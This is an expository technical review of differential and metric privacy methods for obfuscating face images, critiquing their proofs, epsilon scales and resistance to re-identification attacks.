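*Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) applies metric privacy to a phone user in Paris who wants to find nearby restaurants without revealing an exact location. The service can learn the city but not the street. Under ordinary differential privacy, the service couldn't recommend nearby restaurants, because the only data are one person's location, and even a move from Paris to London would have to leave the phone's message almost unchanged.

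The phone sends a random point instead of the true one. The probability density of each point is proportional to e^(−ε·r), where r is its distance from the true location. By the triangle inequality, moving the true location by a distance d changes the density anywhere by a factor of at most e^(ε·d). If ε is 1 per kilometre, this factor is at most about 1.2 for two addresses 200 metres apart and about 150 for two addresses 5 kilometres apart. For Paris and London, the factor is so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing. The reported point is on average 2/ε, or 2 kilometres, from the true one.

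*Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?* (Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González, 2017) translates ε into an attacker's chance of success. If only two places a distance d apart are possible, and they are equally likely, the attacker picks the right one with probability at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε·d)). To keep this limit at 60% for places 200 metres apart, the phone has to report a point that is on average a kilometre from the true location, and more than 2.3 kilometres from it one time in twenty. The noise has to be this strong because the reported location depends entirely on one person's data, as a released portrait does.

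When differential privacy treats any two images as neighbours, a single obfuscated portrait comes out nearly random, so image researchers turned to metric privacy. In *Practical Image Obfuscation with Provable Privacy*, Fan (2019) considered even DP-Pix too strict to produce useful images and proposed making only visually similar images hard to tell apart.

Replacing pixels with features doesn't protect anyone unless noise is added. In *DiffMI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed faces from the feature vectors that recognition systems store, with success rates of 84% to 93% against systems designed to resist such reconstruction.

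### DP-SVD: noise on four numbers

Fan's method, *DP-SVD*, uses singular value decomposition, which expresses an image as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is the product of two brightness profiles, one down the rows and one across the columns. These profiles are the *singular vectors*, and the strength of the pattern is its *singular value*. DP-SVD keeps the few strongest patterns, adds noise to their singular values and rebuilds the image from the noisy values and the original singular vectors. The noise has the same form as in the location example, but with one dimension for each singular value.

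An image with rows (30, 40) and (60, 80) consists of a single pattern with a singular value of about 112. If noise raises this value to 168, the rows become (45, 60) and (90, 120). The image is brighter, but the second row is still twice the first, and the columns are still in the ratio 3 to 4.

Reilly and Fan kept four patterns for each AT&T face. The noise therefore affects only four numbers, while the published image still contains four pairs of profiles with 4 · (92 + 112) = 816 entries. An attacker can apply the same decomposition to the published image and recover the profiles, with small errors from rounding and clipping. An attacker who has the original photograph can compare its profiles with the recovered ones.

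The proof is correct for the singular values, which Fan treats as the sensitive information. The guarantee limits how well an attacker can distinguish two images with the same patterns (singular vectors) in different strengths (singular values). Two people's photographs practically never have the same patterns, so an output possible for one is impossible for the other, and no finite ε holds for the pair. Croft and colleagues had pointed out that the singular vectors might leak information.

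In Reilly and Fan's parrot attack, the re-identification rate was 1% at ε = 0.01, 3% at 0.05 and 58% at 0.1. From there to ε = 10 it stayed between 56% and 63%. This plateau is probably the rate a network can reach from four patterns without noise, so above 0.1 the rate would depend mainly on the number of patterns. The jump from 3% to 58% is harder to explain, because the noise at ε = 0.05 is only twice as strong as at 0.1. With 80 test photographs and a separate network for each setting, the network may have failed to learn at 0.05.

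### Noise inside a face generator

Croft and colleagues designed a method that draws a new face from noisy features. Like k-Same-Net, their neural network has an input switch for each person in its training set. The first layer turns the switches into n facial features, the holder adds noise to these features, and the later layers draw a face from the result. For someone outside the training set, the holder first finds a weighted mixture of people in the training set that resembles that person.

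Features can have very different ranges, so Croft and colleagues normalise them. If feature i has a range of width Rᵢ, the distance between two faces x and x′ is

d(x, x′) = (1/n) · Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / Rᵢ.

This is the average difference as a share of the range. It is 0 for identical features and 1 for two faces at opposite ends of every range.

They prove that adding independent Laplace noise with scale nRᵢ/ε to each feature satisfies metric privacy for this distance. Exchanging xᵢ for x′ᵢ changes the density of a noisy feature by a factor of at most e^(ε|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|/(nRᵢ)). Multiplying these bounds for all n features gives e^(ε·d). Clamping out-of-range values to the nearest valid value and drawing the face are post-processing.

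Croft and colleagues tested values of ε in the hundreds, which they say look high only because of the normalisation. Here is what ε = 300 permits at different distances, with the attacker choosing between two equally likely faces:

| Distance between the faces | Largest shift in the odds | Best possible rate of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.35 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 3.3 million | over 99.9999% |
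| 0.1 | about 10^13 | practically 100% |
| 1 | e^300, or about 10^130 | practically 100% |

Whether ε = 300 protects anyone therefore depends on how far apart two people's faces usually are. Croft and colleagues use 0.01 as an example but make no claim about the right distance. They argue that 0.01 is a larger share of the full range than one record is of a database of thousands. But swapping one record replaces everything the database has about a person, while a change of 0.01 in a face may not be enough to turn one person into another.

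Croft and colleagues also ran a parrot attack, in which they trained a recognition network on obfuscated faces for each value of ε and compared it with a network trained on clear ones. They used two sets of frontal portraits of 67 and 68 people, all in the same coloured shirts. At high ε, training on obfuscated faces helped, because the network learnt to ignore small amounts of noise. The advantage shrank as ε fell, and below about 300 the network trained on clear faces did better. They conclude that a parrot attack would give an attacker little or no advantage at practical settings.

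The result is encouraging, but it doesn't make 300 a safe value. An attacker can run both networks and use the better one. An attacker who knows the generator could also try to recover the noisy features from the face, then calculate how likely each candidate is to have produced them. No network can do better than this calculation if the calculation uses the exact features.

The noise at ε = 300 can still be strong enough to stop many attacks. Suppose there are 512 features and two faces differ by a tenth of the range in every one, for a distance of 0.1. The noise scale is 512/300, or 1.7 times the range. By the DP-Pix formula, the average losses across all features total about 0.86, so a typical output makes the right face only 2.4 times as likely as the wrong one, although the guarantee permits a factor of 10^13. If the same distance comes from a tenth of the features, each differing by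 its full range, the factor is about 1,500. The protection depends on how people's features differ, which the theorem doesn't limit.

### A stricter guarantee for photorealistic faces

In *Differentially Private Imaging via Latent Space Manipulation*, Li and Clifton avoid the question of distance by making any two images neighbours. They use StyleGAN, a generator that draws photorealistic faces from a latent code of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. The holder takes four steps:

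1. Search for the latent code whose picture is closest to the photograph.
2. Clip each number to a range based on 3,500 of the generator's training pictures.
3. Add Laplace noise to each number.
4. Clip the numbers again and generate a face.

The proof depends on the first clipping step, which keeps every input's code within known limits. Without it, an unusual photograph could have a code far outside the observed range, and no fixed amount of noise would be enough to guarantee privacy. With clipping, even a photograph of a dog comes out as a distorted, roughly human face. The proof also assumes that the person in the photograph is not in the generator's training data.

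Li and Clifton divide ε among the 9,216 numbers, giving number j a share wⱼ. If number j has a range of width Rⱼ, its noise scale has to be Rⱼ/(wⱼε). The algorithm and the proof instead give Rⱼwⱼ/ε, which is far too small. With equal shares and ε = 1, the noise scale would be 1/9,216 of the range, and the picture would hardly change. The published pictures at ε = 1 are unusable, so the experiments evidently used the correct scale, 9,216 times the range. With the correct scale, the theorem holds and the identification bound applies to the person shown.

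The difficulty is the size of ε. Li and Clifton found the pictures of little use at every value from 1 to 5,000, and most of their examples use much larger values. *Differentially Private Imaging*, their poster on the same method, shows faces with a privacy loss of 1, 4 or 16 per number, for a total of 9,216, 36,864 or 147,456.

Having many candidates makes identification harder, but not by nearly enough to justify large values of ε. One defense of such values is that the person could be any of thousands on a college campus. With N candidates, however, the bound on the probability of identification reaches 50% when ε is the natural logarithm of N − 1, which is 22.8 for eight billion candidates. At ε = 9,216, the theorem places no practical limit on identification, even if everyone alive is a candidate.

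An attack might still fail, but Li and Clifton measured only picture quality and didn't run a recogniser. At ε = 9,216 the noise scale equals the clipping range. If two people's codes differ by a tenth of the range in every number, the average privacy loss is about 45, so a typical output makes the right person more than 10^19 times as likely as the wrong one. Clipping after the noise doesn't reduce this, because a noisy value beyond both true values favours the nearer one by the same factor however far out it is. To use all this information, the attacker would need the original photograph and would have to recover the noisy code from the picture. A different photograph of the same person has a different code, which makes the attack harder by an unknown amount.

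### PI-Net: a neural network before the noise

The holder may want to change the identity but keep some attributes, such as a smile. This is difficult in StyleGAN's latent code because a single change can affect both age and glasses. *Perceptual Indistinguishability-Net (PI-Net)* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore passes the code through an encoder network, trained to place faces close together if they share the chosen attributes and far apart if they don't. The holder adds noise to the encoded face, and a decoder turns the result back into a latent code for the generator. Ideally, the noise changes a young, smiling face into another young, smiling face.

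Chen and colleagues define *perceptual indistinguishability* as metric privacy for latent codes no more than a chosen distance β apart. The guarantee extends to two faces whose codes are farther apart if every code on the straight line between them is a valid input, because a chain of short steps then connects them and the privacy losses add up to ε times the full distance. Chen and colleagues note that codes close together also belong to people with similar identities, so the guarantee is strongest among people who look alike.

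The noise protects distances between encoded faces, but the definition concerns distances between the faces before encoding. If the encoder moves two faces from 1 apart to 10 apart, noise with a stated ε of 0.5 permits a privacy loss of 5 between them, instead of the 0.5 the definition allows. The proof therefore requires a limit on how much the encoder can stretch distances, and a neural network has no useful limit unless its designer imposes one.

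Chen and colleagues propose clipping the difference between two encoded faces whenever it is too large. They borrowed this step from differentially private training, which clips each person's contribution before adding noise. But a holder who obfuscates one photograph has only one encoded face, so there is no difference to clip. Because the encoder and the released picture stay the same, the step doesn't establish the limit the proof needs. Designers can build networks with limited stretch, but Chen and colleagues rejected the usual techniques because they wanted a separate limit for each group of attributes.

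In tests, a recogniser trained on clear faces re-identified more people when PI-Net preserved four attributes than when it preserved two. Face-detection software found a face in almost every PI-Net picture and in none of the DP-Pix pictures. That helps someone who needs realistic images, but it isn't evidence of privacy, because StyleGAN can draw a convincing face whether its code contains very little noise or a great deal. FID, a measure of realism on which lower is better, fell only from 61 at ε = 0.1 to 59 at ε = 1, although the noise was ten times weaker.

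### Information that goes around the noise

*IdentityDP* (Wen, Song and colleagues, 2021) separates the identity of a face from the other attributes of a photograph. A face recognition network reduces the face to an identity vector, and a second network produces eight layers of attribute maps, which describe the pose, expression, lighting and background. The holder adds Laplace noise to the identity vector, and a third network combines the noisy vector with the unchanged attribute maps.

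Wen and colleagues prove that the noisy identity vector is ε-differentially private, but the proof doesn't cover the finished picture. They extend the guarantee to the picture by calling the last step post-processing. Post-processing can't use the original photograph again, and this step uses attribute maps taken directly from it. As a result, two photographs with different backgrounds produce visibly different outputs however strong the noise is.

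Even the proof for the vector has a gap, because Wen and colleagues set the sensitivity to the largest difference between any two faces in their test set, and a new face could differ from one of those by more. Li and Clifton noticed the same problem in their own method and fixed it by clipping, which would also work here.

Wen and colleagues measured protection by using Microsoft's face verification service to check whether each obfuscated face and its original showed the same person. The service classified them as different people for 91.5% of the faces at ε = 1.1, 90.8% at ε = 6 (the value used in their comparisons), and 1.1% at ε = 800. With 40 candidates and ε = 6, the theorem allows an attacker to identify the right person up to 91% of the time, even from the vector alone.

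The service still matched 8.5% of the faces to their originals at ε = 1.1, when the identity vector should have been almost pure noise. If the vector has 512 numbers, a common length, the noise scale for each number is about 465 times the average difference per number between the two most dissimilar faces. Some matches may be false, but the attribute maps probably also carry some identity information. Wen and colleagues praise the method for retaining unusual hairstyles, beards and glasses.

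Some paths around the noise reveal less. Croft and colleagues built a version of their generator with a separate, noise-free input for sex. They argue that this input reveals little else to an attacker because it has only two values, and adding it barely changed the re-identification rates. A separate expression input works in the same way. The holder can treat these few known facts as part of the attacker's prior knowledge and apply the guarantee to the rest. That isn't possible with eight layers of image features, because nobody knows what they contain.

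When a data holder pastes a generated face into the original photograph, the differential privacy guarantee does not cover the hair, clothes or background, and k-Same has the same limitation.

### Choosing the distance

All guarantees of this kind depend on a chosen distance. Laud, Pankova and Pettai (2020), in *A Framework of Metrics for Differential Privacy from Local Sensitivity*, warn that privacy suffers if the distance between two databases is larger than the data owner wanted. This can easily happen with faces. A generator's code describes expressions and glasses as well as identity, so two photographs of one person may be further apart than photographs of two people.

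Defenders of metric privacy can reply that every form of differential privacy requires choosing a distance. DP-Pix counts changed pixels, which is a worse measure of whether two faces look alike. A learned distance also gives the strongest protection among similar faces, which are the hardest to tell apart by eye. If the attacker has already narrowed the search to people whose faces are within 0.001 of one another, Croft and colleagues' method at ε = 300 lets the obfuscated image change the odds between any two of them by a factor of at most 1.35.

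That reply fails when the candidates look different. Andrés and colleagues describe an attacker who knows that a phone user is at an airport but not which one. Any useful list of nearby restaurants reveals the city, and therefore the airport. An employer trying to identify one of 40 employees in a photograph is in a similar position. The employees may be far apart in face space, so a rough likeness could be enough to pick one out. Although hiding a location within a few streets is often enough, hiding a face among its closest lookalikes is not, unless those lookalikes are also plausible candidates.

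Designers could make the guarantee easier to judge by reporting distances between real people. If half of all pairs in a test set were less than 0.02 apart, a user would know that ε = 300 permits a factor of up to e^6, or about 400, for those pairs and more for the others. To limit the factor to e^0.5 at distance 0.1, Croft and colleagues' method would need ε = 5. With 512 features, the noise scale would then be about 100 times each feature's range, and little of the original face would survive.

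### Why values of ε don't compare

Under metric privacy, ε has a unit, just as a speed does. Andrés and colleagues point out that 0.1 per metre and 100 per kilometre are the same guarantee. For DP-SVD, storing the grey values from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 divides every singular value by 255, so an ε of 0.1 becomes 25.5 without any change in the protection. The methods tested on faces use at least five different scales:

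| Method | What a privacy loss of ε covers | Values in the tests or examples |
|---|---|---|
| DP-Pix | A change in up to m pixels | 0.01 to 10 |
| DP-SVD | A distance of 1 between singular values | 0.01 to 10 |
| Croft and colleagues' generator | Faces at opposite ends of every feature range | Hundreds |
| Li and Clifton's method | Any two photographs | 1 to 147,456 |
| PI-Net | A distance of 1 between latent codes, if the encoder doesn't stretch it | 0.1 to 1 |
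| IdentityDP | Any two identity vectors in the test set | 1.1 to 800 |

Chen and colleagues compare PI-Net with DP-Pix and DP-SVD at equal values of ε and conclude that PI-Net offers a better trade-off between privacy and image quality. Its images do look better, but the methods measure ε on different scales, so comparing their privacy at equal values can be misleading. For example, at ε = 0.1, Reilly and Fan's network re-identified 10% of the DP-Pix faces and 58% of the DP-SVD faces. At ε = 10, the order was reversed, with 81% for DP-Pix and 60% for DP-SVD.

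Croft and colleagues divided their distance by the number of features to make ε roughly comparable across models, but this only partly works. If a designer adds 512 features that are the same in two photographs to the 512 that differ, the distance between the photographs halves and the noise doubles. The same ε then gives that pair stronger protection, even though the faces are no more alike.

Comparing measured re-identification rates avoids the problem of units, but the comparison is fair only if the attacks are equally strong. Reilly and Fan trained a network on each method's output, whereas Chen and colleagues and Wen and colleagues used recognisers trained on clear faces. The only noisy method that Mahloujifar and colleagues tested was their version of DP-Pix, so their study doesn't show how the latent-code methods would perform against the same attacks.

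Some recent work on face privacy uses ε for something other than privacy loss. *Location Matters* (2026) alters photographs so that a generative model trained on them fails to reproduce the person, and uses ε for the largest change allowed in any pixel value. A smaller ε therefore means a less altered picture. The altered photograph is meant to look the same as the original, so a human viewer can still recognise the person. The method succeeds if the attacker's model fails in tests, but the limit on pixel changes doesn't restrict what a different model could learn.

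## Generative replacement without a proof

Most methods that replace a real face with a generated one guarantee neither k-anonymity nor differential privacy. Their designers usually report how often recognition software still matches the new face to the original. The protection depends mainly on what information the generator receives from the original photograph.

### What the generator receives

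Some methods cut out the face and give the generator only the rest of the picture. If b is the rest of the picture, f the face and r random noise, the new face is G(b, r), which doesn't depend on f. Two photographs that differ only inside the cut therefore produce each output with the same probability, which is differential privacy with ε = 0 for such pairs. A black mask gives the same guarantee, and the generator preserves it because it only post-processes the masked picture. A recogniser can learn nothing about the old face from the new one that the surroundings don't already reveal. The outline of the cut must also be independent of the face, or it leaks information as Liu's mask did.

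*Controllable Localized Face Anonymization Via Diffusion Inpainting* (Salar, Liu and Zhao, 2025) comes close to this kind of replacement. Its diffusion model fills in the face region, using the surrounding picture as context. At each denoising step, a correction moves the face's attributes towards those of a synthetic target face. Users can also choose parts of the original face to copy unchanged into the output. A randomly generated target adds no information about the person, but one made to match the original's age or expression carries that information into the output.

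The original face can also leak in a less obvious way. Models such as Stable Diffusion compress a picture before working on it, and each compressed value summarises a neighbourhood of pixels. If the software compresses the whole photograph before cutting out the face, the values next to the cut still depend on the face. Blacking out the face before compression prevents this.

Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026) write in *HYDRO* that methods that remove the face first give strong protection but struggle to preserve facial attributes. The generator gets no information about whether the person was smiling, for example. Many designers therefore condition the new face on the original by giving the generator some description of it.

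Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Inference Intervention*, do this with a diffusion method called ID²Face. It works in four steps, and the first three all use the original face:

1. Locate facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, in the original photograph.
2. Degrade the face region at random and extract features from the degraded version.
3. Draw a random identity vector and make it perpendicular to the identity vector of the original.
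4. Generate a face from the landmarks, the features and the new identity vector.

Landmarks record the expression, but also the distance between the eyes. Yang and colleagues consider the details that survive the degradation "identity-agnostic", but parrot attacks succeed on blurred and pixelated faces, which gives reason to doubt that.

The third step is meant to suppress identity further, but it may add little. If identity vectors have 512 numbers and point in random directions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically within about 0.04 of zero already. Forcing it to exactly zero would let an attacker who could recover the exact vector from the new face search for the candidate whose own vector is perpendicular to it. The generator probably reproduces the vector too imprecisely for this to work on a single picture.

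A method can also reintroduce information about a face after removing it. DeepPrivacy removes the face and generates another from the surroundings and seven points marking the ears, eyes, nose and shoulders. In *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism*, Celona, Bianco and Schettini (2026) replace the seven points with 68 facial landmarks, then correct the lighting and skin colour of the generated face.

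To match the lighting, they separate each picture into *shading* and *reflectance*, the colour of the surface itself, and combine the new face's reflectance with the original's shading. They argue that the identity cues are in the reflectance. But they calculate the shading by smoothing a grey copy of the original photograph while preserving its edges, and shading depends on the shape of the face, so it can carry information about the original face into the new image. The colour correction passes on much less, only the mean and spread of two colour channels.

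### What a similarity score measures

In the usual test, a recogniser calculates the similarity between the identity vectors of the original and the new face. If the similarity is below a threshold, the face counts as de-identified. Testers set the threshold by the *false accept rate*, the share of pairs of different people that the recogniser wrongly accepts as the same person. The recogniser was trained only on clear faces, so this is what Newton and colleagues called naive recognition.

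Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Private?*, applied this test to twelve methods, using 99,928 images of 2,069 people. They started with about 70 million images from four collections, removed poor ones and balanced the rest by sex and ethnicity. Their privacy score is the dissimilarity between each original and its replacement, averaged across three recognisers (ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace). It runs from 0 to 1, and 0 means the identity vector hasn't changed. They also measured how many faces fell below the threshold at a false accept rate of one in 1,000.

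| Type of method | Privacy score | Faces de-identified |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes designed to mislead recognisers (5 methods) | 0.11 to 0.50 | 93–96% for two methods, at most 27% for three |
| Generative adversarial networks (5 methods) | 0.01 to 0.45 | 93–96% for one method, at most 27% for two, none for two |
| Diffusion models (2 methods) | 0.16 and 0.22 | At most 27% |

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to make images and a second to tell them from real ones. CIAGAN, the successful GAN, replaces the whole face, but this makes the images much less useful. On a scale where 1 means no change, it scored 0.08 for keeping facial landmarks in place and 0.47 for preserving visible attributes overall. The other two successful methods, TI-DIM and TIP-IM, leave a face that people can still recognise. TIP-IM also ranked first on an overall score that combines privacy,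 image quality and several kinds of usefulness.

A low dissimilarity score means that an attacker with ordinary software can already match the faces. A high score is harder to interpret. If a method turned every identity vector into its exact opposite, the dissimilarity would be as large as possible, but an attacker could undo the change by multiplying the vector by −1. *k-Same-furthest* had the same weakness.

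*Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) presents a method that scores well on anonymity with standard recognisers, although it is designed so that the original face can be recovered well enough to re-identify the person. The picture still contains the identifying information, in a form that standard recognisers can't use.

Averaging scores across three recognisers helps expose methods that only work against one of them. But the average measures performance against those three recognisers as they are today. An informed attacker can train a fourth on the method's output, so the average does not bound how well that attacker can do.

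### Attackers who adapt

In *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) carried out an early systematic test of whether attackers can reverse face anonymisation. Their attacker runs clear photographs of other people through the anonymisation software and trains a network to turn the results back into the originals. The attacker then applies this network to the target's anonymised picture and gives the restored face to an ordinary recogniser. The researchers trained the network on 4,500 celebrities and tested it on 300 others.

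Of the fifteen methods, eleven were at least partly reversible, including DP-Pix and Snow. Recognition after reversal never exceeded 15% for the other four, which were DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN and two versions of k-Same. Todt and colleagues explain that these four overwrite the identifying information, while methods such as blurring only make it harder to use.

That conclusion supports removing the face before generating a new one, but 15% doesn't prove safety, since a blind guess among 300 people is right only 0.33% of the time. A parrot attack also did better than reversal against DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN, probably because the reversal network had to generate most of the face, and the made-up details caused recognition errors.

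In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapt the recogniser itself instead of restoring the picture first. They keep one copy of ArcFace fixed and train another until its identity vector for a protected photograph matches the fixed copy's vectors for clear photographs of the same person. These include a photograph other than the one that was protected, so the network can't succeed just by memorising pose and lighting. Training used only 2,048 photographs of 1,024 people, none of whom were in the test.

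In the test, they searched for 192 people in a gallery of 107,676 photographs. For each person, either the photograph they searched with or the one in the gallery was protected. The figures show how often the right person came first:

| Method | Recogniser before training | Restoring the face first | Recogniser trained on protected faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 3.1% | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| Protego | 2.6% | 54.2% | 88.0% |
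| PerceptFace | 3.6% | 25.5% | 82.3% |
| WDP | 0.5% | 3.1% | 48.4% |

TIP-IM had the best overall score in *How Private is Private?*, but both attacks almost completely defeated it. The WDP row shows that testing only for reversal can miss a privacy failure, since restoring the face hardly worked but the trained recogniser identified nearly half the people.

These four methods are easy targets in one respect, because they must preserve identifying information to keep a person recognisable to friends while defeating software. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that give a bystander somebody else's face. The attack should still worry designers of conditioned replacement, because it exploits whatever identifying information remains, whether or not the designer meant to keep it.

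WDP also shows how much a naive score depends on the test. Wei and colleagues tested it under the name WeakenDiff and found that it de-identified fewer than 1% of faces. Guo and colleagues' untrained recogniser, however, found the right person only 0.5% of the time, which looks like nearly perfect protection. The first test compared each protected face with the photograph it came from. In the second, a different recogniser had to find another photograph of the person among more than 100,000.

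Protected photographs can be linked to each other even without a trained attack. When both photographs of a person were protected with PerceptFace, the untrained recogniser matched them 91.7% of the time. The method changes each person's face in a consistent way, so the new face works as a pseudonym. A caption that names the person in one picture therefore identifies them in the others.

Some designers report that their methods resist reversal. *NullFace* (2025) describes a diffusion method that pushes the new face away from the original's identity vector. To test for reversal, its designers applied the same kind of push again to the anonymised pictures. Re-identification rose from 0.08% to 0.31% on one dataset and from 0.11% to 0.35% on another. These rates are very low, but the designers assumed that the attacker didn't know the method's settings, and they didn't test an attack trained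 on its output.

The test in *FaceAnonyMixer* (2025) is stronger, because the attacker trains a network on pairs of original and anonymised pictures. The reversal failed for 74% to 99% of faces, depending on the dataset, the recogniser and the threshold. This is evidence of resistance to restoration, but restoration also failed on WDP. A recogniser trained directly on the anonymised faces might do better.

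An attacker may also be able to tamper with a photograph before the holder anonymises it. Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, tested this on FIVA, a conditioned method that uses ArcFace to read the original identity and then chooses a fake one some distance away. Small changes to the photograph make ArcFace misread the face, so FIVA chooses a fake identity based on its distance from the wrong one and may leave the real identity recognisable.

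At a false accept rate of one in 1,000, six recognisers matched an average of 0.17% of FIVA's faces to the right person when nobody had tampered with the input. The match rate rose to 20% when an attacker used FIVA's own copy of ArcFace to design changes to the input, and to as much as 9% when the attacker used a different recogniser. Smoothing the photograph first weakened the attacks that rely on fine noise. Any method that extracts an identity vector from the original could be vulnerable to this kind of tampering, but a generator that receives only the face's surroundings doesn't use such a vector.

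### HYDRO and the noise in the middle

HYDRO, the method that gives Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues' paper its name, adds random noise specifically to prevent reversal. It has five steps:

1. A generator replaces the face, using the photograph and its ArcFace identity vector.
2. A blending step puts back the original background and objects in front of the face.
3. The method adds Gaussian noise to the whole picture.
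4. A diffusion model removes the noise in one step, using the original's identity vector multiplied by −1.
5. A second blending step combines the result with the original photograph again.

To test HYDRO, Rosberg and colleagues trained a network to restore the originals from finished HYDRO pictures, then ran five face recognisers on the restored faces. The table shows how often the recognisers found the right person at a false accept rate of one in 1,000.

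| Version | Standard deviation of noise | Right person found | FID (lower is more realistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 97% | 7.3 |
| Noise left in the picture | 0.04 | 4% | 144 |
| Noise removed by the diffusion model | 0.04 | 14% | 3.9 |
| Noise removed by the diffusion model | 0.10 | 10% | 3.6 |
| Noise removed by the diffusion model | 0.14 | 8% | 4.1 |

The noise weakens this attack. The same kind of attack found the right person 94% to 100% of the time against five comparable methods, and 47% of the time against RiDDLE, which edits latent codes. The main reported success rate of 8% is for the version of HYDRO with noise of 0.14, but the image quality reported for HYDRO matches the version with noise of 0.10, where the attack succeeded 10% of the time.

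Rosberg and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. If x₀ is the picture before the noise, y the picture after the diffusion step, ε₀ the noise and ε_θ the diffusion model's estimate of it, then

x₀ = y + σ(ε_θ − ε₀)/α,

where σ and α are known constants that set the amount of noise. (Neither ε is a privacy loss.) To calculate x₀ exactly, an attacker would need both ε₀ and ε_θ. Rosberg and colleagues conclude that precise recovery is infeasible without them, and call this a strong foundation for HYDRO's privacy.

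The formula is correct, but it isn't a formal guarantee. It would hold even if the noise were a millionth of a grey level. The attacker still couldn't recover x₀ exactly, but the picture would look the same as one without noise, and recognising someone doesn't require an exact copy. The argument also has no definition of neighbouring inputs and no bound on how much more likely an output is for one person than for another, so no ε follows from it.

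An ε can't be calculated from the noise, because the final two steps aren't post-processing. They use the original's identity vector and the photograph itself. IdentityDP's proof failed for the same reason.

The noise would also be far too weak on its own. A colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If two people's noise-free pictures differ by 0.02 in each value, the straight-line distance between them is √196,608 · 0.02, or about 8.9. That is 62 times the standard deviation of the noise at its strongest setting. An attacker who could calculate both noise-free pictures would practically always identify which person a noisy picture came from.

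The table suggests that the later steps do matter. At a noise level of 0.04, removing the noise increased the attack's success from 4% to 14%. This may be because the cleaner picture is easier for the attacker's network to use, as with the filtered irises, or because the diffusion model and the second blend put back information about the person. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but a version whose last steps used only the noisy picture could.

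The way HYDRO trains its generator could allow another attack. Part of the training penalty is 1 + cos(v, v′), where v and v′ are the identity vectors of the old and new faces, and this part is smallest when the vectors are exact opposites. An attacker could therefore multiply the new face's vector by −1 and look for the nearest match. Other parts of the penalty may keep the vectors from becoming exact opposites, and later steps may disturb this relationship. Rosberg and colleagues didn't test this attack or a recogniser trained directly on HYDRO's output.

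### Faces from the training data

A generated face can also look like a real person who was never in the photograph. Generators are trained on real faces and sometimes reproduce them, so a replacement could protect the person photographed by making the picture seem to show another real person.

*Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) found that an obvious check for leakage is unreliable. The check counts the generated faces whose similarity to the nearest training photograph exceeds a threshold. The study compared nine sets of synthetic faces with four sets of real ones. For two of the real sets, practically every synthetic face exceeded the threshold, even when the generator had never used those photographs.

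The size of the real datasets explains much of the apparent copying. At a false accept rate of one in 1,000, comparing each synthetic face with 494,000 photographs should produce about 494 false matches. The recogniser also matters. For one pair of datasets, the share of apparent copies was 0.3% with one recogniser and 97.4% with another.

Their alternative, *Scaled Overlap*, first measures how similar each real face is to the nearest face of a different real person. It then gives the percentage chance that a random synthetic face is closer to its nearest real face than a random real face is to the nearest face of someone else. A score of 50 means that synthetic faces are no closer to real people than real people are to each other, and a higher score suggests copying. By this measure, three of the nine sets (CemiFace, SFace2 and IDNet) leak identities.

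The leak was worst in CemiFace, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues trace it to the identity vectors that steer the generator. Those vectors come from a recogniser trained on real people, so a real identity can appear in the synthetic images even if the image generator hasn't memorised a photograph. Replacement methods that use random identity vectors could have the same problem, because methods such as ID²Face also learn from real faces which vectors are plausible. Most of the synthetic images seem to draw on several real people at once, which makes an exact double of any one person less likely.

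Face recognisers trained on synthetic faces can retain traces of the real data behind those faces. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the real dataset behind each of eleven such recognisers, choosing from seven candidates, and succeeded in 54.5% of cases. Identifying a dataset reveals much less than identifying a person in it.

The training data can undermine even a generator that receives only the surroundings. If the generator memorised the photograph that the holder wants to anonymise, the hair, clothes and background might be enough for it to fill in the real face. The result of ε = 0 would still be correct, because changing the pixels inside the cut wouldn't change the output. But that result assumes a fixed generator and doesn't cover what the generator had already learned about the person in training.

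## Protecting a person rather than one patch of one image

Removing a face before generating a new one gives ε = 0 only for the removed pixels in that one photograph. The person shown usually needs more protection, because an attacker can also use the rest of the photograph and any other pictures of them. A guarantee can cover some of the pixels, one region, one whole image, or a person across all their images.

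The table shows the total privacy loss between two people when the stated ε is 0.5. The first row uses Fan's DP-Pix with m = 16 on the AT&T faces.

| What the guarantee covers | Neighbouring inputs | One photograph | 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some pixels | Images that differ in up to 16 pixels | 322 | 32,200 |
| One region | Images that differ only inside the face region | 0.5 for the face, no limit for the rest | 50 for the faces, no limit for the rest |
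| One image | Any two images | 0.5 | 50 |
| One person | Collections that differ in all the images of one person | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the last row corresponds to differential privacy for tables, where neighbouring datasets differ in all of one person's data. To provide this guarantee, the holder has to cap the number of photographs each person appears in and divide ε among them. With a cap of 100, each photograph gets an ε of 0.005 and needs 100 times as much noise. For DP-Pix with m set to the whole AT&T picture, the noise scale rises from about 20,500 grey levels to about 2 million.

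### How ε adds up over an album or a video

Suppose the holder obfuscates each image separately, with fresh noise, and any two images count as neighbours. The ε values of the images then add up, by the composition rule. With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss grows more slowly, because n images increase the straight-line sensitivity by a factor of √n instead of n. The table gives the highest possible rate of correct identification among 40 people under both kinds of guarantee. In the last column, the noise in each image has a standard deviation of four times the sensitivity.

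| Images of the same person | Total ε at 0.5 each | Ceiling from ε | Ceiling for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 5 | 79.2% | 12% |
| 100 | 50 | practically 100% | 71% |
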